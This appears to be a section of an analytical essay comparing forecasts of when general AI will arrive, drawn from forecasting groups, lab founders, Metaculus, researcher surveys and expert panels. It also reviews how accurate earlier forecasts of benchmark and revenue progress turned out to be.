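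The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier models had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) then moved it earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year rather than three. He estimated that the time horizon doubles every four months, so this change alone brought his forecast forward by about six months.

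By August the team trusted time horizons less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers. In November, thezvi reports, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Between April 2025 and January 2026, his median for AI that outperforms the top experts had moved from 2031 to 2035.

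Forecast changes of several years in each direction suggest wide uncertainty, though it is reasonable to revise a forecast when the evidence changes. Thezvi gives the superhuman researcher a somewhat under 50% chance of arriving in 2027, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His estimate seems more reasonable, because the speed-up across all developers was smaller than at Anthropic and judgement remains a weakness.

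### Two of Google DeepMind's founders

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, separates two kinds of general AI. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI can do everything the human mind can achieve, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. Under his test for minimal AGI, a system has to pass all the typical human tasks, and then teams with full access to it have to search for months without finding a weakness.

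In September 2026, Legg was still "comfortable" with 50% and said it was too early to claim that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He raised the figure to 65% in late November, Inc. Russia reports, amid a run of scientific results obtained with AI. That report uses the term AGI without qualification, but the new figure is presumably for minimal AGI, as his 50% was. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, his estimate of the interval would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034.

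In 2024, Legg still gave even odds of general AI by 2028 but described practical deployment as "decades away", because AI had to become cheaper and robotics had to mature, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). His forecasts are therefore compatible with a short transition in what AI can do and a very long one in the work it actually does.

Demis Hassabis has shortened his forecast faster. Tom's Guide reports that in December 2025 he expected general AI in five to ten years, that in May 2026 he expected it around 2030, and that he later moved the date to 2028 or 2029. He has acknowledged that he phrased some of his warnings urgently to get governments and economists to pay attention. His definition of general AI may also have shifted. Marcus quotes him in January 2026 as requiring all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity behind general relativity, and physical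 skills. Robots would have to improve extraordinarily quickly to meet that standard by 2029.

### Metaculus as a direct estimate of the length

Forecasters on the website Metaculus predict when a "weakly general" AI and a "general" one will arrive. The weaker system has to hold a typed conversation well enough to pass as human, do well on a reading puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The stronger one has to pass a two-hour conversation test with expert judges, answer questions across many academic subjects, write programs and assemble a model car.

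In July 2026, the median forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker system (from about 1,800 people) and October 2032 for the stronger one (from about 1,900), a gap of four years and two months. These are among the few forecasts that bear directly on how long AI might stay between two levels of generality, rather than when it will reach one.

However, subtracting one median from the other doesn't give the median length. Suppose there are only three equally likely futures:

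| Future | Weakly general AI | General AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| B | 2028 | 2038 | 10 years |
| C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |

The median dates are 2028 and 2036, eight years apart, but the median interval is one year. To estimate the interval properly, Metaculus would have to ask each forecaster about both dates together. The two groups of forecasters are also not identical.

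The date for the weaker question may also depend partly on when someone runs all the tests on a single system, since models could do most of what it requires well before 2026. The later date is partly a forecast about robots, because its tests include the model car. Four years is therefore a rough guess at the time between passing two particular sets of tests, and the transition, if dated from GPT-3, began long before the first set could be passed.

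### Surveys and panels that expect a longer wait

AI researchers have given much later dates. In the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, their median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues report that a survey one year earlier gave 2060 and 2164. Rewording the question can shift the answer by ten to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. The medians suggest that many researchers expect a long wait, but they are too unstable to be of much use in choosing between 2040 and 2050.

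In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median answer was 2050, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave 2047.

Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. The experts' median chance of that was 80%, and their median year if it happens was 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050. The standard is also high, because failure in a single occupation would delay the date, and a panel may take years to agree about a system that already exists. The panel's members answered before METR's November reports, which might have changed some minds.

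### Multiplying ten steps

The most pessimistic calculation is in *Transformative AGI by 2043* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They asked whether AI, including robots, would be doing nearly all valuable work by 2043 for $25 an hour or less. They split the question into ten requirements, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones were met, and multiplied the estimates together.

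| Requirement | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers find suitable algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it is cheap enough | 16% |
| Good robots become cheap and plentiful | 60% |
| Factories make enough chips, with enough electricity to run them | 46% |
| No serious delay from regulation, AI's own warnings, war, pandemics or depression (five requirements) | 38% |
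| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten such numbers almost guarantees a small result. Ten steps with a 58% chance each would give the same 0.4%. If the true chance of each were 80%, the total would be 11%, and at 90% it would be 35%. Being a little too pessimistic about every step therefore makes the total far too low.

Success at one step also makes the others more likely. If researchers found the right algorithms, AI could help design the robots and chips, and investors would pay for the factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this, but it is hard to imagine each scenario in turn and adjust the estimates enough.

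Most of the pessimism comes from their definition, which requires low cost, robots and mass production. Without those requirements, their own numbers give about 9%, which is still low but more than 20 times their published figure. The 9% is closer to an estimate of whether AI will have general ability.

### How long each forecast makes the transition

Counted from GPT-3 in May 2020, the forecasts imply these lengths:

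| Forecast | What ends the transition | Implied length |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance of less than 8 years |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI (presumably) | 65% chance by 2028, or about 8 years |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "general" AI tests, including the model car | 12 years |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 27 years |
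| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 30 years, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 96 years |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | AI and robots doing nearly all work cheaply | More than 99% chance of over 22 years |

Definitions explain much of why some forecasts are later than others, because those that require robots or the actual replacement of workers tend to give later dates. But the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered quite similar systems, and their forecasts are more than 20 years apart. They disagree mainly about the pace of progress.

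### How earlier forecasts did

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results in October. Many of the predictions came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he had joined in 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
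|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
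| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd's own forecasts were too slow partly because he expected the faster trend since 2024 to fade. He also misjudged benchmark curves. Going from 2% to 4% can take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that looks stuck near zero may be about to climb quickly.

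The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026, though mathematicians have not finished checking it. Two months later, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Inc. Russia reports that the proof has more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that it passed the main independent technical checks by 27 November. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had not yet recognised it.

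Forecasters at AI companies erred the other way, expecting progress too soon, but by less. Todd found that what company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held over longer periods, which nobody has tested, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would become two to nine years.

The *AI 2027* scenario also predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75% with the data available by July. Todd estimates 70% to 90%. But the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

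This record is a good reason to give less weight to the panel's median of 2050, because forecasters who expected the benchmark results years later than they came probably expect general AI too late as well. It supports the shortest forecasts less strongly, because the biggest errors came on tests with checkable answers, where reasoning training works best, and none of the questions measured whether a model can learn a job over several months. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

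Few forecasts of general AI itself have reached their predicted dates. Anthropic's will be among the first to do so. The company predicted that "powerful AI", roughly a system more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into a checkable claim and judged it unlikely to come true.
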